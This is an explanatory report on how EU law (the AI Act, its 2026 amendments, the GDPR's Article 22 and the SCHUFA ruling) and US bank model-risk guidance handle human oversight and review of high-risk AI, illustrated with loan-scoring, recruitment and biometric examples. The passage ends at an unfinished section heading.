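# Human oversight and independent review of high-risk AI in EU and US regulation

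## What is reviewed, by whom, and under which rules

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, overrule and stop it while it is in use. Independent review means examination by someone with enough distance from the system's development to judge it objectively, though regulators disagree about how much distance is enough. Both matter most where AI helps decide something serious, such as who gets a job, a welfare benefit or a loan. The European Union regulates such systems through a general statute, the AI Act. The United States has no such statute, and the main text on how US banks should check their models is guidance from the federal bank supervisors.

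Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score personal loan applications. A woman applies, the system gives her a low score, and the bank refuses her the loan. Someone could check three things.

When a bank's AI scoring system refuses a woman a loan, a review can examine three things. The first is the refusal itself, including whether the system had her income right and whether someone at the bank should have overruled the score. The second is the scoring system as a whole: how often it is wrong across all applicants, whether the data behind it were sound, and whether it does worse for some groups than for others. The third is any later change to the system. For example, the bank might retrain it on newer loans six months later, so that the same woman would now get the loan, but whoever approved the old version has not approved the new one.

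A review of individual decisions, of the system as a whole or of a particular version cannot replace the other two. A loan officer who reads files one at a time may spot a mistyped salary but will struggle to notice that the system underrates nearly everyone who is self-employed. A statistician who analyses the whole portfolio can find that pattern but won't see the typing error. Even if both do their work well, their findings may apply to a version that the bank has since replaced.

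Of the possible reviewers, the bank's own staff are closest to the individual decision. A human is "in the loop" if a loan officer has to approve each refusal before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the officer watches the running system and can step in. Colleagues of the people who built the system could review it as a whole. They know it best but may share the builders' assumptions and deadlines. A separate unit with its own managers could also review it, as could an outside body such as a consultant or a certification company. The further reviewers are from the developer, the less familiar they tend to be with the system.

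### The AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) splits responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a bank buys its scoring system from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the system for its own use, it is both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

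Among the uses it permits, the Act regulates high-risk AI systems most strictly. A system can be high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside assessment and the system is either a product covered by that law or a safety component of one. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

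Personal loans come under essential services in Annex III, which covers systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit scores, except for fraud detection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place a system that scores only companies outside the high-risk class, even where an owner's personal credit backs the company's loan. A bank could therefore run two similar models and have to meet the high-risk requirements for only one.

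Under the Commission's draft, the bank's supplier could not avoid the high-risk class by adding a loan officer who signs off each decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer doesn't change. Systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work and pose no significant risk are exempt, and the human's role can help show that a task is of that kind. But the exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people, and scoring someone's finances seems almost always to involve profiling. The supplier also couldn't avoid the class by splitting the system up, because the Commission would assess components that together shape a decision about a person, including linked AI agents, as one system.

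Once a system is in the class, the Act treats the refusal, the scoring system and the later change differently.

The deployer is largely responsible for the refusal. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, a paper from a European financial-industry association, lists correct use, human oversight and monitoring among deployers' duties. To make that oversight possible, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it. The applicant also has some recourse. According to Eduverse's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices AI systems already in use, and can obtain an explanation of an individual decision based on an Annex III system.

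In the conformity assessment, the provider shows before marketing that the whole system meets the Act's requirements. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, every Annex III area except biometrics, and therefore credit scoring, follows "internal control", with no notified body (an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out these assessments). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies its own design and development process. The steps mention no one else, so close colleagues of the developers may do all of it.

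The rules are stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or common specifications where these exist. Otherwise, a notified body must take part. Systems in Annex I products follow the assessment route in the product law concerned. The Commission may later require notified bodies to take part in assessments in the other Annex III areas, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available.

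A later change needs a new conformity assessment if it is a substantial modification. This is a change made after the system is placed on the market that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects compliance, or a change in the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. The bank's retraining might or might not qualify for this exception, depending on what the provider documented in advance.

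### When the EU rules apply

None of these high-risk duties applies to the bank yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The high-risk obligations were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products.

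*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates. In force since 27 July 2026, it sets 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Cooley, a law firm, says companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

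The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 43, on conformity assessment, is in another part of the Act and kept the general date of 2 August 2026. That makes little practical difference, since the assessment tests a system against requirements that don't apply until the later dates. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission would still begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models and prohibited practices on 2 August, and that chatbots would have to tell users they are talking to an AI.

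The amended law is also more lenient towards older systems. If the bank puts its scoring system into service in November 2027, the high-risk rules that start in December will apply to it only if the system later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. (Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030 instead.) Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as the system being "substantially modified", but the enacted phrase differs from the Act's defined term, and a bank's lawyers could argue that the two have different meanings. A lender with an older system thus has a reason to leave its design unchanged, or at least to argue that each retraining falls short of a significant change.

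The 2026 amendments also changed which systems count as high-risk. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. They also took machinery largely out of the Act's direct scope and required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Credit scoring is still high-risk. National authorities are still mainly responsible for enforcement for banks, although the amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain other systems.

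### US bank supervision

Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, observes that the EU chose law, while governance initiatives elsewhere consist largely of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The United States has no federal statute that sorts AI systems by risk and requires an assessment of the dangerous ones before sale. The rules depend on the sector, and for a bank's scoring system the natural place to look is bank supervision.

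In US banking, review applies to models, whether or not anyone calls them AI. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers statistical credit scores, whether the borrower is a person or a company, but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories.

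Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output, whereas the EU's AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. When a bank's system wrongly refuses a loan, the main concern under the AI Act is the harm to the applicant. In model-risk terms, the refusal is chiefly lost business, and a wrong approval may cost the bank more. Reviewers with these two aims can therefore test the same system for different errors.

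The main check is validation, which assesses whether the model performs as expected, how reliable it is, and what its limits are. It involves examining the model's design and data, and comparing its outputs with later outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid. Validation generally comes before first use, although the agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model earlier, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. They also look for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who have the standing to get a model changed.

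If the bank buys its model, the AI Act makes the software firm, as provider, responsible for assessing the system before selling it. The US guidance instead makes the bank responsible for validating the model, using its own staff or outsiders, even though the vendor may keep the code and data secret.

In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a cover letter dated 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from April 2011. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew its copy of the 2011 text and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine-learning scores but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". In April they planned to ask for information on how banks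 use such systems. If the bank had a language-model agent decide on the loan, it would have to work out suitable controls for that agent from its general risk management.

### Guidance and law

An EU regulation is law in every member state without further national legislation. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them will face fines, capped for most obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

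The US guidance has no such force. The agencies write that it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. This qualification fits a footnote in the joint text, in which the agencies keep the right to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could therefore still pursue a bank whose careless validation had endangered it, but would have to base the case on the unsafe practice or the violation of law, not just on a departure from the guidance.

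The EU issues advice as well as law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The company loan example rests on a document of that kind, which is still in draft. But a firm that ignores the Commission's reading risks breaching the AI Act, which prescribes how the firm must assess its system. A US bank that ignores the model-risk guidance faces no equivalent statute on validation.

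### The positions and the questions between them

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to understand, overrule and stop a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Under European data-protection law, a decision counts as human only if the person involved has real influence over it. In their 2011 guidance, the US agencies argued for reviewers who are separate from a model's developers. Their 2026 guidance gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the reviewer's place in the organisation. EU rules allow planned changes to a system to be assessed in advance, but an unplanned change that affects compliance requires a new assessment.

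They part on three questions, all of which depend at least partly on evidence:

1. Do human reviewers catch an AI system's errors, or does automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, lead them to approve most of what they see?
2. Do reviewers who are separate from the developers find more than capable colleagues would?
3. Can anyone approve in advance a self-modifying pipeline, an automated process that retrains, replaces or rewrites parts of an AI system without a person making each change?

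## The EU requirement that a person can understand, overrule and stop the system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make human oversight possible for every high-risk system, including the bank's credit score. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to suitable people. The 2026 amendments postponed both articles but did not change the wording of Article 14.

### Why a person must be able to intervene

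The Act's other requirements for high-risk systems are mostly preventive. The provider has to manage risks, check its data, document the system, make it keep logs, explain it to the deployer, and make it accurate, robust and secure. Suppose a software firm has done all of this for a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, including testing it on thousands of old applications and correcting a bias against women. An employer then uses the tool to hire a warehouse manager. It marks down one applicant for a four-year gap in her CV, which she has because she had cancer. The firm never tested how the tool treats such gaps, and the result may be unlawful disability discrimination. A recruiter who reads the CV can see the problem, but this helps the applicant only if the recruiter can change the ranking.

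According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". The words "in particular" mean that the legislators intended oversight to address other risks as well, so a provider could not skip it by arguing that its testing had left no risks behind.

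Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, are not binding but help readers interpret the articles. *Recital 73* adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits it cannot override and respond to its human operator. It should also help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. In the recruitment tool, a built-in limit might cap the number of rejections it can send in a day without a recruiter's confirmation.

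*Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary published by In Principle, makes a broader argument and traces the idea to the EU's high-level expert group on AI. It argues that only people can understand the wider context in which a system operates and recognise the risks that arise there, even if the system outperforms them at the task. That is plausible for the recruiter, who may be worse than the tool at predicting which applicants will stay in the job but knows that the employer has changed the job since advertising it. The argument is weaker if the overseer sees only what the tool displays. It also assumes that people notice errors when they have the chance, an assumption that experiments on automation bias have tested.

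### Design, aim and division of labour

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design and develop the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The software firm therefore cannot supply an opaque ranking tool and leave the employer to work out how to supervise it. The article doesn't define "effectively".

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published a non-binding guideline with more practical detail, based on Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, in which companies and authorities try out compliance together. The guideline describes interfaces for overseeing AI as usually still at an early stage, and recommends ones that both technical and non-technical staff can use. In one invented example, a system proposes welfare payments to families. The official in charge should see, in plain language, how accurate the system's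 predictions have been and whether similar families get similar results, and technicians should see the same information in technical form.

The aim stated in paragraph 2 covers both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An employer that bought the tool to shortlist applicants might use it to choose which staff to make redundant. A provider that can foresee this must take it into account when planning the oversight. The aim does not cover purely commercial harm. If the tool overlooks a good salesman for no discriminatory reason, the harm falls mostly on the employer.

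Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that sorts CVs for a recruiter who reads all of them needs less oversight than one that rejects applicants by itself. AESIA says that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the other checks and governance have to be.

The same paragraph divides the measures between the provider and the deployer. The provider builds some into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the software firm might build in a two-day delay before any rejection goes out, and instruct the employer to have someone read 50 rejected CVs a week. The firm has to identify both measures before it sells the tool.

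A provider may use either type of measure or both, and paragraph 3 does not expressly give priority to built-in measures. This leaves some room for a provider to leave the difficult part of oversight to its customers. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technical association VDE, points out that the provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. The provider will therefore at least have to justify its choice in writing. If 50 CVs a week proves far too few, an authority can ask why the provider thought it was enough.

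### The five abilities, shown on a recruitment tool

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose the recruitment tool gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, shortlists the top twenty and emails a rejection to everyone else. A recruiter at the employer oversees it.

The recruiter must first be able to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results. The provider might explain that scores are reliable for conventional CVs but not for those with long career gaps. It might also supply a chart of average scores by day. If everyone who applied on Monday scored below 10, the recruiter would suspect a fault in the document upload before concluding that the applicants were weak.

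The recruiter must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as a shortlist does. VDE's summary lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure, but the Act requires only that people can stay aware of it, and a recruiter who is aware of the bias can still follow the scores.

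AESIA's guideline goes further and suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its users notice. In the welfare example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot this, mark it as wrong and enter the right range. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in user training, then analyses users' responses. For the recruitment tool, the employer could plant a top-ranked applicant who lacks a licence the job requires.

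A mode that plants errors would measure what people do, which is more informative than a record that they attended a course. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. However, a recruiter who knows it's a test will probably look harder than on an ordinary working day, so a good result shows that the recruiter can catch such errors, but not how often they will do so in practice.

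The person overseeing the system must also be able to interpret its output correctly. A score of 62 could mean that the applicant has a 62% chance of doing well in the job, ranks above 62% of the other applicants, or matches 62% of the terms in the advertisement. Each meaning would justify a different decision. AESIA recommends aids such as language adapted to the reader and counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. If the recruiter learns that the applicant with the four-year gap would have scored 81 without it, the recruiter can see that the gap lowered the score.

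The recruiter must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the tool, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For a sensitive post, this could mean reading every application without the tool. The recruiter could also ignore a score, move the applicant with the gap onto the shortlist, or withdraw a rejection already sent. If the tool locked its ranking and the recruiter had to ask the software firm to make each change, the design probably would not meet this requirement.

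Finally, the recruiter must be able to intervene in the tool's operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state depends on the system. If someone stops the recruitment tool halfway through a batch, half of the applicants may already have received rejections while the rest hear nothing. A safer design would hold all unsent emails and pass the applications to a person. AESIA's guideline calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan so that the underlying work can recover.

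### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. AESIA distinguishes this search of a large population from the narrower comparisons that unlock a phone or let staff into a building. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

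Suppose a stadium lawfully uses face recognition to find banned fans, and the system matches a man at the gate. Two staff members must "separately" compare the images before the guards turn him away. The value of the rule depends heavily on that word. If each reviewer would wrongly accept one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in twenty-five (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second reviewer just trusts the first, the rate stays at one in five. Real pairs will probably fall in between, since a lookalike who fools one person may well fool another.

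The rule has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Paragraph 5 gives no test for what is disproportionate, and these are fields in which a false match can do the most damage, such as by leading to a wrongful arrest. A stadium might therefore have to use two reviewers when a police force needs only one.

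The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out other limits on police use of "post-remote" identification, which includes searching recorded footage after the event. To look for a particular suspect or convicted person, the police need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for an initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective, verifiable facts. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They also may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, so they need something more than the match, though not necessarily a second reviewer.

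### What the deployer must do

Article 14 gives people the means to intervene, but they also need to know when to do so. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

For the employer, competence would mean a recruiter who knows what the job involves, and training would cover the tool and its weaknesses. Authority means the recruiter can put a rejected applicant on the shortlist without first persuading the manager who bought the tool. The Act doesn't define support. TechDispatch's *Human oversight* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends sufficient time for review and stable, healthy and fair working conditions. It also cautions against assuming that operators can do the task. Review time is the easiest of these conditions to check. A recruiter with two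 hours to review 400 rejections has 18 seconds for each.

The employer, as deployer, must also follow the provider's instructions when using and monitoring the system. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

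If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. For example, a recruiter can override the score of one applicant marked down because of an illness, but an employer that found thirty such cases would probably have to stop using the tool. If a serious incident occurs, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

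If EU financial services law already regulates a deployer's internal governance, as it does for banks, the deployer fulfils the monitoring duty in Article 26 by complying with those rules. The bank with the loan-scoring system would therefore not need a second monitoring process. It must still assign oversight to competent people with real authority, because the exception refers only to monitoring. It is less clear whether the bank must also follow the Act's own procedure for suspending a risky system, because that procedure is in the same subparagraph as the monitoring duty.

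Breaches of Article 26 come under the Act's usual €15 million cap on fines, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act operator obligations 2026 compliance guide* (2026), which predates the postponement of the high-risk rules. The guide adds that deployers cannot delegate their Article 26 duties by contract. An employer risks a fine if it fails to arrange oversight properly, for instance by assigning an untrained temp, but Article 26 does not treat it as a breach when a trained recruiter with enough time and authority misses an error.

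### What Articles 14 and 26 do not require

Neither article requires a person to approve every output of a high-risk system. The overseer must be able to override any score, but the tool may send out rejections that nobody has read, provided that the oversight as a whole is proportionate. The rule on biometric identification supports this reading, because it requires approval before any action and the legislators wrote that as an additional requirement for that one kind of system.

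AESIA recommends more than this minimum. Under its guideline's general principle, "human in command", people always keep ultimate responsibility and make the critical decisions. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually also recommends a human in the loop, even when the volume of actions is high. It defines a human on the loop more narrowly than usual, as someone who can only reverse an action afterwards. It does not particularly recommend this arrangement, because some harm to fundamental rights is hard to undo.

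The recommendation suits the welfare example, in which an official can examine applications one at a time and no decision is needed within minutes. It suits the guideline's insulin example less well. In that example, an AI system proposes doses for a patient with a pump, and a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient receives it. The doctor couldn't do this if the pump changed the dose every few minutes. An employer with 5,000 applicants could technically comply by having a recruiter click "approve" 5,000 times, but that might be worse than having the recruiter look carefully at 200 doubtful cases.

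Under either arrangement, AESIA wants the system to record both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. This is easy to do and makes it possible to calculate how often people depart from the system. The figure is hard to interpret by itself, though. A recruiter who changes two scores in a thousand may have an excellent tool or may not be reading the CVs. To tell which, someone has to re-examine a sample of the cases and count how many scores were wrong.

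EU countries may also keep or adopt rules that protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI, and may allow collective agreements that do the same, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A country could therefore require human approval of every AI-assisted dismissal. The provision less clearly covers job applicants, who don't yet work for the employer.

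The articles also do not require the overseer to be independent of the people who built the system, although the overseer must have competence, training, authority and support. If the employer had developed the recruitment tool itself, the engineer who designed the scoring could oversee it. Even the two people who check a biometric match may both work for the organisation that runs the system, and may both have helped to build it.

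There is a reasonable case for letting a system's developers oversee it, because an overseer has to recognise faults quickly and they may be the best at that. The Act also requires a separate conformity assessment of the whole system, although for most Annex III systems the provider carries this out itself. But an engineer who helped build a system may find it hard to accept that its scoring is at fault, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 guards against this. The requirement that overseers have authority ensures only that they can intervene if they want to.

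Article 14 also doesn't set a standard of performance, such as the share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to judge compliance that range from checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight works in a particular setting. An auditor using a checklist might tick an item confirming that the overseers know about their tendency to trust AI too much. The recruitment tool could pass the checklist but fail an empirical test if the recruiters accepted most of the planted errors. Much therefore depends on whether the technical standards steer providers towards checklists or empirical tests.

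### A draft standard that could make oversight testable

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, authorities presume that a system which conforms to it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act, so providers would much rather rely on a standard than argue about what "effectively" means.

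The standard for Article 14 is still a draft, prEN 18229-3, written by a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. In February 2026 VDE still expected a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split it into three, and *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists human oversight as the third part. According to the British standards body BSI's page on the draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Most of its readers will therefore be providers, and employers that only use a bought tool will be affected through the provider's instructions.

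DIN, the German standards body, sells the full draft, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) makes the draft's table of contents public. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires.

A section on risk management includes the heading "Reaction timeframe", after one on identifying risk scenarios. This heading is presumably for working out how long a person has to act before harm occurs. A recruiter has no time to stop a wrong rejection if the recruitment tool sends it at once. If the tool holds rejections for two days, a tester can measure whether recruiters find and correct planted errors in that time, and "able to intervene" would become a test that a provider could pass or fail.

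The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review, in ordinary usage, means examining outputs after the event. The recruiter might read a sample of last week's rejections, which is useful while the vacancy is still open.
- Alert-triggered intervention means that a person acts on a warning, for example when the share of older applicants on the shortlist suddenly drops.
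- Continuous monitoring means that someone watches the system as it runs. This makes more sense in the control room of a power network than in a recruitment office.

None of the three headings mentions approving each output in advance, which AESIA usually recommends for high-risk systems, though the draft may cover it in its text. Only the section on remote biometric identification has a heading that plainly suggests blocking unreviewed outputs, in line with the special rule in Article 14.

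Another heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters evidently accept that some systems act too fast for anyone to step in, as an automatic safety control in a power network might. The heading leaves open the important question of what a provider has to do instead. The next heading, "Overload and conflict", presumably concerns overseers who receive more alerts than they can handle, or whose tasks conflict. A recruiter with 18 seconds per CV would be an example.

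The draft separates "awareness" of automation bias from "testing" for it. If the final standard makes testing compulsory, it will add a requirement that Article 14 does not spell out. AESIA's forced-error mode is one possible method, but the table of contents doesn't show whether the draft uses anything like it or sets a pass mark. Without a pass mark, a provider could run the test, record a poor result and still claim to have complied.

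The heading "limitations on residual risk" comes under the measures that deployers implement. It may limit how much risk a provider can leave for its customers' staff to catch, which would narrow the gap in paragraph 3 of Article 14. There are separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state, which match the actions in paragraph 4. A tester could check each function individually.

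The section on biometric identification has a heading on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". This most likely refers to the reviewers' independence from each other, since the Act requires two people to verify a match separately. One mechanism could be hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second. Nothing in the heading suggests that the reviewers must be independent of the developer, and no other heading in the draft mentions independence.

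DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry, in which anyone affected could comment, ran until 7 October. No outcome appears to have been made public by early December. When the European Parliament's researchers updated their briefing on 21 October, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had been published. The rest were still in development, and CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines for the set in April and August 2025.

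In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards. If an enquiry ends positively, they may skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18229-3, the first published standard could be very close to the August draft, regardless of the comments. The plan may have since changed, however. In December 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reported a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, which implies that the committee would deal with at least some of them before publication.

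The process for developing these standards has drawn complaints. One complainant asked the Commission who employs the experts on the joint committee, and requested the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The complaint went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. If the experts' employers sell high-risk systems, they have an interest in whether the oversight standard requires a test or only a completed checklist.

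Until the Official Journal lists a standard on human oversight, a provider has to show compliance with Article 14 directly. It can draw on AESIA's guideline, which the agency plans to update, or on ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document whose draft was open for comment until February 2026. Neither gives it the presumption of conformity. Firms designing recruitment tools for the December 2027 start therefore have to decide for themselves how long a recruiter needs to catch a mistake.

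## When human involvement counts as a real human decision

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act ensure that a recruiter can change an AI system's score, but an employer can comply with both and still send out rejections that nobody has read. European data-protection law focuses instead on the person who receives the rejection. It rests on the view that someone who stands to lose a job, a loan or a benefit is owed a decision that another person has actually made, and that signing off on a machine's output doesn't count as making one.

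People can hold this view without thinking the machine is less accurate. Suppose the bank's scoring system predicts defaults better than its loan officers do. The woman it turned down may still want to tell someone that her income fell last year only because she was on maternity leave, and to hear why that does or doesn't matter. A loan officer who has considered her case can answer her, while one who only clicked "confirm" can do little more than repeat the score. When the European Commission proposed the forerunner of the present rule in 1992, it also warned that a computer's result can look so objective that decision-makers give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility.

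A weakness of this view is that a loan officer who applies a printed table of cut-offs and refuses to listen treats the woman just as badly, and the rule on automated decisions does nothing to stop that.

Under several laws, a person's part in a decision changes which rules apply, so regulators and courts need a test of whether that involvement is real. Without one, a company could escape those rules by paying someone to approve automated decisions without reviewing them.

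### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

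A decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a human takes a real part in the decision from the start, Article 22 and its safeguards don't apply.

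Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities interpreted it in guidelines revised in February 2018 and later endorsed by their joint body, the European Data Protection Board. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect the organisation to record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

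Even a senior loan officer at the bank would fail this test for lack of data if they saw only the score and a "confirm" button. A trainee with the whole file would also fail if only the head of lending could reverse a refusal, because the trainee would lack the authority to change the outcome.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. The drivers did not have to prove what had happened inside Uber. This matters because an outsider can almost never tell how long a reviewer spent on a file or what was on the screen.

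### When the score is already the decision

The authorities apply their test to the person who makes the final decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice had to rule on whether the decision might have been made before that person saw the file.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the result to lenders. One lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weights of the different factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The woman challenged this before the court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered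 the score.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Calculating the score was plainly automated profiling. To assess the score's effect on the loan applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

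The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score came about, so the woman would have had nobody to ask. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protected her without her having to invoke it.

A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions for the score itself. It cannot rely on the loan officer's involvement if that officer mostly follows the score. The same reasoning could well apply to a firm that scores job applicants and sends the results to employers. If the bank runs the scoring software itself, only one company is involved, and the main question is again whether its loan officer has real influence on the decision.

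"Draws strongly" is an imprecise standard, and the Court set no percentage. A lender might refuse 97% of applicants with low scores because its officers never look further, or because they look carefully and usually find that the score was right. To tell these cases apart, a court would need to know what else the officers considered and what they decided when that information contradicted the score.

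### A pending change to Article 22

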